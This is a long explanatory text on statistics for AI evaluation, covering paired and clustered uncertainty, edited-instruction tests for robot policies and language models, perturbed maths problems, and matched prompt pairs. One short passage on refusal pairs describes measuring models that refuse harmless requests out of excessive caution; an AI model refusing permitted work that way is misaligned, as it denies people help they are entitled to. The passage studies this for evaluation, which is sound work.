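Pairing usually makes a difference easier to detect. Miller explains that when two models answer the same questions, the same ones tend to be hard for both, so subtracting one score from the other cancels out this shared difficulty. If the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports a larger gain from combining pairing with repeated answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of a paired difference falls from 4 percentage points to between 1 and 2 when the evaluator also averages over repeated answers.

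But pairing can increase the standard error when the evaluator compares originals with edits. The parser usually got one sentence in a pair right and the other wrong, so the results are negatively correlated, at about −0.5. The paired standard error of the drop is 7.0 points. Treating the originals and edits as separate samples would give 5.6 points and make the evaluator too confident. The correct 95% interval for the drop runs from about 5 to 32 points.

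McNemar's test compares the difficulty of the original and edited versions, but it can't show whether a model responds to the edits. Consistency is needed for that. A parser that always chose the verb would get only the original right in 75 pairs and only the edited version right in another 75, so the test statistic would be zero.

Robot tests often have too few pairs for the formula. When b + c is below about 25, it is safer to calculate the exact probability that b + c flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the observed results. If a policy passes only the pivot in six pairs and only the edited case in one, that probability is 12.5%. If only five pairs have one pass and one failure, even a split of five to none has a probability of 6.25%, so the result can't meet the usual 5% standard.

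Miller's formula for planning a test adapts easily to pairs. To detect a drop of δ four times out of five at the 5% level, an evaluator needs roughly

7.85 × (s − δ²) / δ²

pairs, where s is the share of pairs in which exactly one member is right. For a 10-point drop and s = 0.3, this is about 230 pairs. With the parser's s of 0.76, it is nearly 590. The models that ignore edits most are therefore the ones whose drop is hardest to measure, which is another reason to look at consistency, where their failure is obvious.

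### Related cases carry less information

Most standard formulas for uncertainty assume that cases are independent. Edits of the same pivot aren't, since they share a passage or a room and usually most of the instruction. Suppose that n cases come in groups of m, and that any two results in the same group have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent cases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, known as the design effect. The number of independent cases that would give the same precision is

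n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If r is 0, the formula gives n, the number of cases. If r is 1, every case in a group gives the same result, and the formula gives n / m, the number of groups.

This effect could be severe in the apartment experiment of Anwar and colleagues, whose 75 runs fall into five groups of 15, one for each furniture arrangement. If r were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the 75 runs would be equivalent to 75 / (1 + 14 × 0.5) = 75 / 8, or about 9 independent runs. The 95% margin of error for a success rate near 50% would then be about 32 percentage points either way, compared with 11 for 75 independent runs.

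Nobody has measured r for this experiment. In education, where researchers assign whole classes to treatments, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20. Results from a robot repeating the same route in the same room are probably more alike than those from two students in a class. With r = 0.1, the 75 runs would give as much information as about 31 independent runs, and with r = 0.9, as much as between five and six. Five rooms are too few to estimate r well, so it is better to add rooms before adding repeats.

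Language datasets have the same problem on a larger scale. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for groups, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the standard error was 1.34 points when correctly adjusted for groups and 0.44 without the adjustment. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having about a ninth as many questions. On RACE-H, a set of school reading questions that also come in groups, the two errors differed by only 10%, so an evaluator can't assume the same correction for every dataset.

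The usual method is to treat each set as a unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests models with several paraphrases of each question, estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. For a contrast set, this means resampling a pivot together with all its edits. If two pivots share a passage, their sets belong in the same group. *evalci* (2026) is a software library for paired and grouped calculations directly on the output of common evaluation programs.

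The design effect applies to an average over all the cases. A comparison between kinds of edit within the same rooms is less affected, because a difficult room lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels out. When the two cases in a pair have opposite answers, their results can be negatively correlated, as the parser's are. The formula then gives the parser's 300 sentences an effective sample size of more than 600. This extra precision isn't a sign of a good model, since a model that ignores every edit scores exactly 50% on any sample of such pairs and so has no sampling uncertainty in its accuracy.

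### Scoring a movement instead of an answer

A robot policy outputs numbers that specify a small movement. Unlike a label, which either changes or stays the same, these numbers usually change a little whenever the instruction does. An evaluator can wait until the end of the trial and record whether it succeeded or which object the gripper touched, as in the grounding rate. To find out whether the instruction affects the next movement, the evaluator needs to decide how large a change counts.

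In September 2026, Jin, Liang and Shen proposed a way to do this in *STAGE*, with a benchmark called SAT-Bench. They give a policy an instruction, a LIBERO camera image and the robot's current state, and record the action it produces. Then they change only the instruction and record the new action, so any systematic difference between the actions comes from the words. Nothing has to move, so the test avoids the rearranging that makes robot contrast sets laborious.

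The main test has 600 target swaps. Of these, 255 replace the black bowl with the ramekin, for example by changing "pick up the black bowl" to "pick up the ramekin". Another 213 replace the bowl with a cookie box, and 132 replace the middle drawer of a cabinet with the top drawer.

Each action consists of seven numbers, which control the arm's position, its rotation and the gripper. These have different scales, so Jin and colleagues divide the difference in each dimension by that dimension's standard deviation for the policy. They then combine the seven results into one distance:

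D(a, a′) = √( Σ ((aᵢ − a′ᵢ) / σᵢ)² ).

Two unrelated actions from the same policy would typically be about √14, or 3.7, apart on this scale.

The threshold for each policy and setting comes from rewording the original instructions without changing their meaning and measuring how far the action moves. It is the 95th percentile of these differences. A target swap counts as having an effect only if it moves the action further than that. Since 5% of the paraphrases also exceed the threshold, a policy that treats a new target just like a new wording should score about 5%.

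OpenVLA scored 6.8%, with a 95% interval of 4.8% to 8.8%. That is about 41 swaps, compared with the 30 (5%) that paraphrases alone would give, and the interval includes 5%. A version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO scored 5.7%. Octo, another open policy, scored 42.7%, so the test can detect a response to the target. The intervals come from resampling individual examples, which involve only three pairs of objects, so the true uncertainty is larger if results within a pair are similar.

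Despite these scores, OpenVLA does react to its instruction, but a harmless rewording affects it nearly as much as a different target. The median target swap moved its action by 1.20 and the median paraphrase by 1.07, both well over a quarter of the distance between unrelated actions. The score also has a weakness here, because a policy that overreacts to paraphrases gets a high threshold and then looks insensitive to everything else. Publishing the paraphrase distances alongside the percentage makes it easier to tell overreaction to paraphrases from insensitivity to the instruction.

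### Checks on the threshold

A single cutoff can miss a general shift that stays below it, so Jin and colleagues also calculate the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen target swap moves the action further than a randomly chosen paraphrase. Chance is 0.5. OpenVLA scores 0.573 when the target's name is swapped, and 0.583 when the instruction identifies the target only by its position. With 600 examples on each side, these effects are probably real, but they are very small. The paper also gives two different figures for the average paraphrase distance, 1.108 in one table and 1.237 in another. The average for name swaps is 1.268.

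Octo reaches an AUC of 0.929 on BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings from real robots. This shows that the measure can separate the two kinds of edit, but the score isn't fairly comparable with OpenVLA's scores on LIBERO, because the images are different and the new instruction could ask for an entirely different task.

Pooling all the swaps and all the paraphrases also loses information, because some images make the policy more sensitive to any change in wording. An evaluator could instead compare a swap and a paraphrase for the same image and count how often the swap has the larger effect.

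OpenVLA scored low even when the old and new targets lay in clearly different directions. Of the 496 swaps where the directions differed by more than 30 degrees, only 5.2% passed the threshold. Of the 44 that differed by more than 45 degrees, two did (4.5%). A low score might be reasonable if the targets lay in almost the same direction, because the right first movement would then hardly change.

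The instructions were clear enough to follow. In the position test, an instruction might ask for "the object to the right of the black bowl". Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, identified the intended object from the image in 95.8% of cases, while OpenVLA's action passed the threshold in 7.7%. OpenVLA scored 7.0% on instructions that combined several conditions and 4.8% on ones that changed the order of steps. The 4.8% figure is less reliable because three outside annotators agreed only 69% of the time about which step should come first.

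### Instructions that a robot should not carry out

Jin and colleagues also gave OpenVLA 1,800 invalid instructions. A third were blank, a third named an object that wasn't there, and a third prohibited the original task, as in "do not pick up the black bowl". By their measure, OpenVLA carried on regardless in 92.7% of cases: 91.0% for blank instructions, 94.0% for absent objects and 93.2% for prohibitions.

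"Carried on" means only that the first action stayed within the paraphrase threshold of the action for the original instruction. Jin and colleagues did not check whether the arm picked up the bowl. Since 95% of paraphrases also stay within the threshold, telling OpenVLA not to do something changed its first movement barely more often than rewording the request did. The measure also counts an arm that lurches towards some other object as having held back.

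Octo's response to a prohibition can depend heavily on the wording. In 800 cases, its action changed by more than the threshold 68.5% of the time when the instruction was to leave an object alone, but only 15.0% of the time when the instruction used "do not". A contrast set with only one form of prohibition would have given a misleading average.

A test of refusal also needs valid instructions, because a robot that never moves would pass every invalid case. Jin and colleagues built a filter called VISA, which checks each instruction before letting the policy act on it. VISA cut the share of invalid instructions the policy acted on from 92.7% to 2.8%, while still allowing 94.0% of valid ones. On 300 invalid instructions with less predictable wording, it let 22% through.

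### Whether the arm moves towards the right object

An action can change a great deal and still be wrong. For the position test, Jin and colleagues compared the direction of the arm's movement with the direction of the intended object and that of one competing object. OpenVLA's first movement pointed more towards the intended object in 54.5% of cases and more towards the other in 28.5%, and was too close to call in 17.0%. (The paper's tables disagree about whether this was the original OpenVLA or the fine-tuned version.)

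With only two candidates, an arm that picked one at random would be right about half the time. OpenVLA chose correctly in about two thirds of the cases where its choice was clear, but the new instruction can't explain much of that accuracy, because it rarely changed the action by more than a paraphrase would. In many cases the arm was probably already moving towards the correct object. Octo responded far more often, in 37.5% of the position tests, yet its movement pointed towards the intended object in only 57.2%. Sensitivity to the instruction and accuracy in following it therefore need separate scores.

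One action is also a small part of a task, so Jin and colleagues ran the fine-tuned OpenVLA for 20 steps from 300 starting states, once with the original instruction and once with one naming a new target. The arm approached the new target in 79.7% of runs under the original instruction and in 69.7% under the instruction that named it. The first movement had some predictive value, since the arm went on to approach the new target in 87.2% of runs when that movement pointed towards it and in 57.1% when it pointed towards the competing object. These figures don't measure whether the robot could finish the task.

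### Looking inside the policy

Jin and colleagues trained probes on OpenVLA's internal representations to test whether the model lacked information about the target. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes identified the named target every time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the instruction names the target, and a probe given only the instruction's representation, without the image, did just as well.

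The position test is a better check because its instructions leave out the name. On 180 test pairs, the probes detected the change of target every time with the full input, 59.4% of the time without the image, and 65.6% with the wrong image. OpenVLA had evidently combined the words with the image well enough for a simple classifier to find the target, but only 9.4% of its actions passed the threshold.

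But a probe can detect information that the rest of the network never uses, so these results don't show what the part that produces movements relies on. Jin and colleagues tried to test this more directly by taking the internal activity produced by the new instruction and inserting it at one layer while the policy processed the old one. If that layer's activity controlled the choice of target, the arm should have switched targets. In 100 examples, 7% of the actions passed the threshold, compared with 8% when they changed the instruction itself. They consider this check preliminary. It covered a single layer, so the information about the target could still affect the movement by another route.

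## Language models under edited instructions

Most instructions to a language model have no single right response, so responses to edited instructions are hard to score. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, avoids this problem by including only requirements that a short program can check. Each of its 541 prompts sets a task, usually a piece of writing, with one or more requirements drawn from 25 types, such as a minimum length, no commas, or an answer in JSON, a structured data format. Recent models do very well on it; GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, met all the requirements in 95.9% of the prompts.

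Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested whether such scores hold up when the prompts change slightly. Their benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine closely related prompts, which they call "cousin prompts", to every IFEval original, so each original is a pivot in a set of ten.

### A pilot with word limits

The project began with 48 IFEval prompts that specify a length, such as a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words. GPT-5-mini turned each prompt into a template with blanks for the number and the relation ("at least", "at most" or "around"). A program then filled each template with every combination of the three relations and the 76 multiples of ten from 50 to 800, producing 10,944 prompts.

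The success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fluctuated as the number of words requested changed, most of all when the instruction used "around". Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, even though the new limit can't be harder to meet, because any post within 600 words is also within 610. The larger Qwen3-32B was unstable in the same way.

A model may meet one length limit and overshoot another without misreading either number. Dong and colleagues normally use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The same prompt then always gets the same response, but a new number can change an early word and therefore everything after it. This makes each number somewhat like a new random draw. A model that tends to write close to the limit will overshoot on some draws, whether the limit is 600 or 610.

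### Three kinds of edit

For the full benchmark, a language model wrote three edits of each kind for every original prompt. The blog post illustrates all three kinds:

| Edit | Example | Requirement that the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The same request for at least 400 words, in other words | Unchanged |
| Added distractor | Also asks for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs | Unchanged |
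| Changed constraint or task | "Around 450 words" instead of "at least 400 words" | Changed if the constraint changes, otherwise unchanged |

Rephrasing is a behaviour-preserving edit. Adding a distractor changes what a good response looks like, but the program still checks only the original requirements, so a model that ignores the distractor passes. Constraints such as "answer in JSON" have nothing to adjust, so when a prompt had only such constraints, the editing model changed the task and kept the constraints.

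A model can therefore lose marks for ignoring an edit only if the edit changes the constraint itself, and even then it may not. In the example, a post of exactly 450 words satisfies both the original and the edited request. IFEval++ mostly tests whether a model keeps meeting requirements when the prompt around them changes, and much less whether it notices that a requirement has changed, which is what contrast sets were originally meant to test.

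### Checking the edits

GPT-5-mini also checked the edits. Its prompt included the code that would later score the responses, so it could compare each instruction with what the code would test. Dong and colleagues refined this checker on 900 cases with planted errors, of which it caught 898. It then caught 2,997 of 3,000 new ones. Language models are less reliable at judging grammar, which is a less definite question than whether a prompt matches a piece of code. Planted errors may still be easier to spot than the ones an editing model makes by accident.

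The original prompts also had faults, and Dong and colleagues revised about 50 of the 541. One prompt required the letter "o" at least six times, but the program checked for fewer than six. Another included instructions both to repeat a passage containing commas and to avoid commas. The largest group, 29 prompts, required all capitals or all lowercase but didn't specify that the answer had to be in English, which the program assumed.

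As further evidence that the edits are valid, Dong and colleagues note that GPT-5 passed 78.4% of the complete sets. Nearly all of those sets must be sound, but the result doesn't show how many of the other 21.6% contain a faulty prompt. If just 1% of the edits were faulty, about 9% of the sets would contain at least one faulty edit.

### Results for 46 models

The score, reliable@k, is contrast consistency on sets of k prompts, so reliable@1 is ordinary accuracy on the originals. Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models. GPT-5 had the highest reliable@10, at 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3% from its IFEval accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop, 61.8%, from 58.0% to 22.2%.

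Training matters as well as size. Llama-3.1-70B scored 57.1% on whole sets, while Llama-3.3-70B, its successor with the same number of parameters, scored 71.0%, the highest score among the open models.

Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval but 7th on whole sets. Its exact place on whole sets means little, because the models ranked second to eighth all scored between 61.2% and 63.4%, and the standard error of a score based on 541 sets is about two points. Its gap from the two models tied for second place is more informative, falling from seven points on IFEval to less than two on whole sets. The IFEval ranking would have misled a buyer who needs a model to cope with many versions of a request.

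The table gives four models' scores by kind of edit. Each set in the three middle columns contains the original and three edits of one kind, so set size doesn't affect comparisons between those columns.

| Model | Original only | With rephrasings | With distractors | With changed constraints or tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
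| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

Llama lost only 3.2 points when it had to handle three rephrasings as well as the original, but 12.1 points with three distractors. Adding an unrelated formatting request made it fail requirements it had otherwise met, so sensitivity to wording is evidently not its main weakness. The other models show the same order, with the smallest losses on rephrasings. Dong and colleagues plausibly suggest that the other two kinds of edit make a response harder to plan. If so, part of the loss comes from extra difficulty rather than inconsistency.

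The final kind of edit most resembles a classic contrast set, but its column mixes changed constraints with changed tasks. To test whether models ignore a new number, an evaluator would have to score the changed constraints separately and check whether the failed responses satisfied the old number.

Models met some requirements much less consistently than others. On average across six strong models, 99.1% of responses included a title in the requested format, and the models got all ten versions right in 96.0% of sets. For responses entirely in capitals, those figures were 79.7% and 38.7%. GPT-5 got every version right in only 44% of the capital-letter sets, though there were just 25 of them. Dong and colleagues suspect that models are poorly trained to recognise which tokens contain lowercase letters.

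### How the errors cluster

If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt and its errors were independent, it would pass all ten prompts in about 66% of sets (0.959¹⁰). It passed all ten in 78% of sets, so its errors tend to fall in the same sets.

The errors cluster only partly, though. If GPT-5 was as accurate on the edited prompts as on the originals, it made about 222 errors in 5,410 responses. Those errors would fall in just 22 sets if GPT-5 got every version of certain prompts wrong and made no other errors, and in about 185 sets if they were independent. GPT-5 actually failed about 117 sets, with an average of about two errors in each. If its accuracy across all ten versions was 94%, which may be more realistic, the average would be nearly three. Either way, GPT-5 handled most versions of the prompt in a typical failed set, so testing the original alone would often have missed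 the problem.

By the same calculation, Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest model, would have scored 0.4% if its errors were independent, but it scored 22.2%. Evidently it nearly always handles some prompts and nearly always fails many others. Its relative fall of 61.8% is large mainly because its accuracy was low to begin with, and is not evidence that edits disturb it more than they disturb GPT-5.

### Randomness or the edit

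A model can fail one version of a prompt because of the edit, or because it sometimes fails that kind of prompt regardless of wording. To compare these causes, Dong and colleagues gave four models each original IFEval prompt ten times, sampling at a temperature of 1, and counted the prompts each model got right all ten times.

| Model | Original once | Same prompt ten times | Ten versions once each |
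|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

Llama lost 6.5 points from repetition and another 14.6 when the ten prompts differed. The three Qwen models lost between 16.6 and 20 points from repetition alone, more than half of their total loss. An evaluator who saw only the first and last columns would attribute the entire loss to the edits.

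The subtraction is only approximate, because the repeated prompts used random sampling and the ten versions used greedy decoding. A cleaner test would run every version several times with the same settings. If r is the number of runs and p is the share of them that a version passes, the variation due to the edits is roughly

(variance of p across versions) − (average of p(1 − p) / (r − 1)).

The second term is the variation that chance would produce if the edits had no effect. Imagine one model that passes each of ten versions 80% of the time, and another that always passes eight of them and always fails the other two. With a single run of each version, both would typically pass eight. With ten runs of each, the subtraction would leave about zero for the first model but all of the variation for the second, whose results don't change between runs. Someone should read the two edits that the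 second model fails, whereas the first model needs a retry or a more careful decoding method.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) shows how unstable single results can be even when the question stays the same. It tested 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions in 32 prompt formats, which varied the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples. It calculated how reliably one format shows which questions are hard for a given model, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between formats. With a single format, no model exceeded 0.65. Averaging over all 32 formats gave at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

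A standard formula predicts the reliability g(n) of an average over n formats from the reliability g of one:

g(n) = n × g / (1 + (n − 1) × g).

With g = 0.65, an evaluator needs five formats to reach 0.9. So when a model passes a pivot but fails its edit in one format, that pair is weak evidence that the edit caused the failure. The average over hundreds of pairs is much more reliable, because chance differences in the two directions largely cancel out.

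Much of the inconsistency involves instructions that a model can follow but doesn't follow every time. Dong and colleagues let models answer each prompt several times and counted the prompt as passed if any response met the requirements. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama-3.3-70B's single-attempt score of 71.0%, and the gains levelled off at around 12 attempts. This remedy requires a program that can pick out a correct response, which is possible for word limits and JSON but not for most of what people ask for. Greater reasoning effort usually helped too, though it made Qwen3-32B worse.

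Training on cousin prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 34.8% to more than 45%, while training on a general instruction dataset slightly lowered it. But the training prompts, like the test prompts, were edits of IFEval, and Dong and colleagues removed only exact copies of test prompts. A training prompt could differ from a test prompt by just one number, so the gain may not extend to other instructions.

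### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In November 2026, Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, objects or layout.

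The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model was right consistently, across repeated runs and all the variants. All five succeeded at least once in every family, so they sometimes failed at things they could do. The gap was much wider among weaker models. The lowest consistent score in Kelly and colleagues' main comparison was 18.6%, though every model in it scored at least 98.5% when one success in several attempts was enough.

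GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, meaning it was inconsistent on about 8% of the families. Faisal misreads this as showing that even the best model fails nearly 8% of the time, but the five best models got only 2% to 4% of individual questions wrong on a single try.

The family score reflects both randomness and sensitivity to edits, so it can't be used alone to measure either. Kelly and colleagues also score repeated runs of individual questions, and an evaluator interested in edits should compare the family score with these repeat scores. If a model's family score is no lower than its repeat scores would predict, the variants gave the model no more trouble than it already had with the seed.

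Their method of choosing questions breaks Gardner and colleagues' rule for contrast sets. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The filter also puts those five models at a disadvantage, because some seeds were included due to a chance error by one of them. The gap between single-try and consistent scores is safer evidence because both scores come from the same questions, but its size still depends on how hard those questions are.

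Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. IFEval++ has no images, so it could not detect part of the weakness that Kelly and colleagues found.

### Edits that defeat a memorised method

A model can pass an edited problem by using a shortcut, even when the edit changes the right answer. For example, a problem might ask for the smallest value of x + 4/x when x is greater than 0. By a well-known inequality, the answer is twice the square root of 4, which is 4. If an editor changes the 4 in the problem to 9, the right answer becomes 6. This edit exposes a model that has memorised the original answer, but a model that has memorised the method can still pass without understanding when the method applies.

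If the editor keeps the 4 but changes "x is greater than 0" to "x is at least 3", the method still gives 4. That value occurs only at x = 2, which the new condition excludes, so the right answer is 13/3, at x = 3. This edit is as small as the previous one, and it detects a model that applies the method without checking whether it still applies.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) makes both kinds of edit to problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Its "simple perturbations" leave the original method usable, and its "hard perturbations" make it fail, even though the text changes little. The original problems all come from the hardest of MATH's five levels, as *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) explains. An earlier dataset, Functional-MATH, turned MATH problems into templates whose numbers a program can vary without limit. Such templates are easy to produce and protect well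 against memorised answers, but every version needs the same skills, so a memorised method works on all of them.

Hard perturbations often make the problem itself harder, as *MATH-Perturb* acknowledges, so a lower score could mean either that the model misapplied a familiar method or that it recognised the change and couldn't solve the new problem. The wrong answers help to separate these explanations. In the example, a model that answers 4 has almost certainly used the old method, whereas an answer of 5 suggests some other mistake. An evaluator can therefore work out in advance what the old method would give for each edited problem and count how often the model gives that answer. As another control, evaluators can have people solve both versions, as Gardner and colleagues did for four of their datasets.

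This kind of test needs to be repeated regularly because models have become much better at mathematics since early 2025. A stronger model may solve the harder problems easily but still use a familiar method when one condition of a familiar problem has been changed, and only the edited problems can show whether it does.

### Requests that a model should refuse

Paired prompts can also test whether a model refuses the right requests. "How do I pick the lock on my front door?" is normally a reasonable request, but it stops being one if the door is a neighbour's and the user adds that the neighbour mustn't find out. A model that reacts to the phrase "pick the lock" will refuse both requests, while an overly compliant model will answer both.

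Adding separate harmless requests to a test of harmful ones would show whether a model refuses too often, but not which words trigger the refusals. The two requests in a matched pair share nearly all their wording, so a model that answers the harmless one and refuses the harmful one must have responded to the difference. An evaluator should report the number of pairs in which the model refused both requests, which measures excessive caution, and the number in which it answered both, which measures excessive compliance.

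The labels need more care than in mathematics, because what a model ought to refuse depends on its developer's policy. If only the word "neighbour's" were changed, the edited question would be ambiguous, since people do help neighbours who have locked themselves out. The added detail makes the edit larger but the label defensible. A model's decision is also most likely to vary between runs when a request is near the boundary, so evaluators should run each member of a pair several times before attributing a refusal to the edit.

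## Robot policies under edited instructions and scenes

Several VLAs succeed in more than 90% of LIBERO trials. LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects barely moved, so a policy can score this high by repeating the movement it learned for each task. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how the policy would handle a new instruction or a rearranged table.

### Moving and replacing objects

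In October 2025, Zhou and colleagues released LIBERO-PRO, which makes five kinds of edit to LIBERO's tasks. Object edits change an object's colour, texture or size, and environment edits change the background or the lighting. Position edits move the objects, instruction edits reword the request, and task edits change the target or the goal. LIBERO-PRO limits the size of each edit and also sets a minimum difference between the edited task and the original.

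Zhou and colleagues ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 trials on each task. Position and task edits lowered scores the most. *Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores by suite. OpenVLA scored 0% under both kinds of edit in all four suites, and π0 scored 2% in one suite and 0% everywhere else. π0.5 scored between 8% and 38% under position edits, but only 1% or 2% under task edits.

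A separate test moved the target object by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4 units. In the failed trials, the gripper went to the object's usual place. Zhou and colleagues don't define the unit. If it is a metre, as in most robot simulators, 0.2 units is 20 centimetres, which is a large move on a table. Results at several distances are still more useful than a single score, because they show how large an edit has to be before a policy fails.

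In one LIBERO task, the robot has to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm still reached for it and the gripper closed on nothing. When they kept the bottle but changed the instruction to "xxx" or a string of random letters, the arm moved almost exactly as before and reached for the dressing.

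The only sensible response in these cases is to stay still, which LIBERO's demonstrations don't teach. The cases are therefore unfair tests of obedience, but they suggest that a familiar scene is enough to trigger the trained movement. Zhou and colleagues illustrate them with pictures and give no counts, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

### Keeping the scene and changing the task

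A position edit leaves the instruction unchanged, so a failure shows that the policy depends on familiar positions, not that it ignores language. LIBERO-CF, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead keeps LIBERO's scene layouts and assigns a different task that is possible in the same scene. Its 50 tasks are divided into four suites: fifteen target objects that were only part of the background during training, ten target a different object, ten are longer tasks with new targets, and fifteen use objects absent from the fine-tuning data.

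Fang and colleagues ran 50 trials per task and gave each policy two scores. The "faithful" score is the share of trials in which it did the new task, and the "biased" score is the share in which it did the old training task. The table also includes the grounding rate, the share of trials in which the gripper touched the object the instruction named.

| Policy | Success on LIBERO | Touched the named object | Did the new task (faithful) | Did the old task (biased) |
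|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT almost never did the new task. It rarely touched the right object, so poor motor control can't be the main reason. π0.5 touched the named object in only 30.8% of trials and finished the task in 13.2%, so it failed in more than half of the trials where it reached the right object. Part of the fall in its success rate from 96.9% to 13.2% therefore comes from movements it had not been trained on. A low biased score isn't always a good sign, since π0 did the old task less often than π0.5 but also did the new task less often.

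Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSemanticBench*, use a score that separates choosing from grasping more exactly. A simulated robot receives a multiple-choice question and has to pick up the block that carries the right answer. If T is the share of trials in which it grasps the correct block, G is the share in which it grasps any answer block, and N is the number of blocks, the score is

(T/G − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N).

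A policy that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always chooses correctly scores 1. On arithmetic questions with four blocks, OpenVLA-OFT's scores imply that it grasped a block in about 97% of trials. It grasped the right one in only 10.3%, while random choice would give about 24%. π0.5 had the highest average score of nine policies, at 0.05. A policy could fail these questions by getting the sum wrong as well as by not following the instruction, but an evaluator could use the same formula for simple requests such as "pick up the ramekin".

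Fang and colleagues attribute the errors on LIBERO-CF to what they call vision shortcuts, in which the image alone triggers a trained movement. Their image-only control supports this, since OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeeded in more than half of ordinary LIBERO trials without an instruction. When they removed the old target from the scenes in the first suite but kept the new instructions, the average success rate of the three policies rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, and their grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4%.

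Removing an object also leaves fewer things to pick up by mistake, so even a policy that chose at random would improve somewhat. But while the old target was still there, OpenVLA-OFT touched it in 84.7% of trials and the named object in 6.8%, which random choice can't explain.

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) classified task changes by which part of the instruction differs. They added 59 tasks to LIBERO's original 40 without changing any scene, then ran π0.5 for 20 trials on each task. It succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

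| Part that changes | Example | New tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The bowl becomes the ramekin | 38 | 29.3% |
| Destination | The plate becomes the stove | 13 | 0% |
| Description of the object's place | The bowl right of the ramekin becomes the bowl right of the plate | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action | Moving the bowl becomes opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

Hou and Zhao conclude that π0.5 ignores destinations more than anything else, but the contrast between objects and destinations comes largely from the choice of scenes. Of the 260 trials with a new destination, 240 used LIBERO-Spatial scenes, where every demonstration ends with the bowl on the plate. In that suite, π0.5 also succeeded in only 3 of 160 trials with a new object, compared with 220 of 600 in the other two suites. It can distinguish destinations when its training requires this. It scored 97% on the original LIBERO-Goal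 tasks, which include putting the bowl on the plate and putting it on the stove in the same scene.

A policy that still does the old task after its instruction changes may have misunderstood the new instruction rather than ignored it. *Ground, Guide, Act* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) separated these explanations by comparing a new instruction with an empty one in the same scene. In LIBERO-Object scenes, OpenVLA-OFT lifted the old target in 90% of 50 trials with an empty instruction. When the instruction named a different object, it lifted the old target in 94% of trials and never lifted the new one. In 96% of the pairs of runs, one with each instruction, the policy lifted the same object first both times.

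The two runs agreed 90% of the time for π0.5 on LIBERO's long tasks and 86% of the time for π0 on a simulated two-armed robot. If these policies had used the new instructions but misunderstood them, the runs should have differed more often. The result also fits OpenVLA's low scores on SAT-Bench, where naming a new target barely changed the arm's first movement.

### Why passing a rewording test proves little

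*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) tested several policies on LIBERO-PRO, with 200 trials for each combination of suite and edit type. The table shows the success rates of four existing policies, averaged over the four suites.

| Policy | Reworded instruction | Changed appearance | Changed position | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 59.0% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
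| X-VLA | 82.9% | 78.4% | 1.6% | 16.4% |
| VLA-Adapter | 90.8% | 73.8% | 0% | 19.8% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 86.0% | 26.8% | 24.8% |

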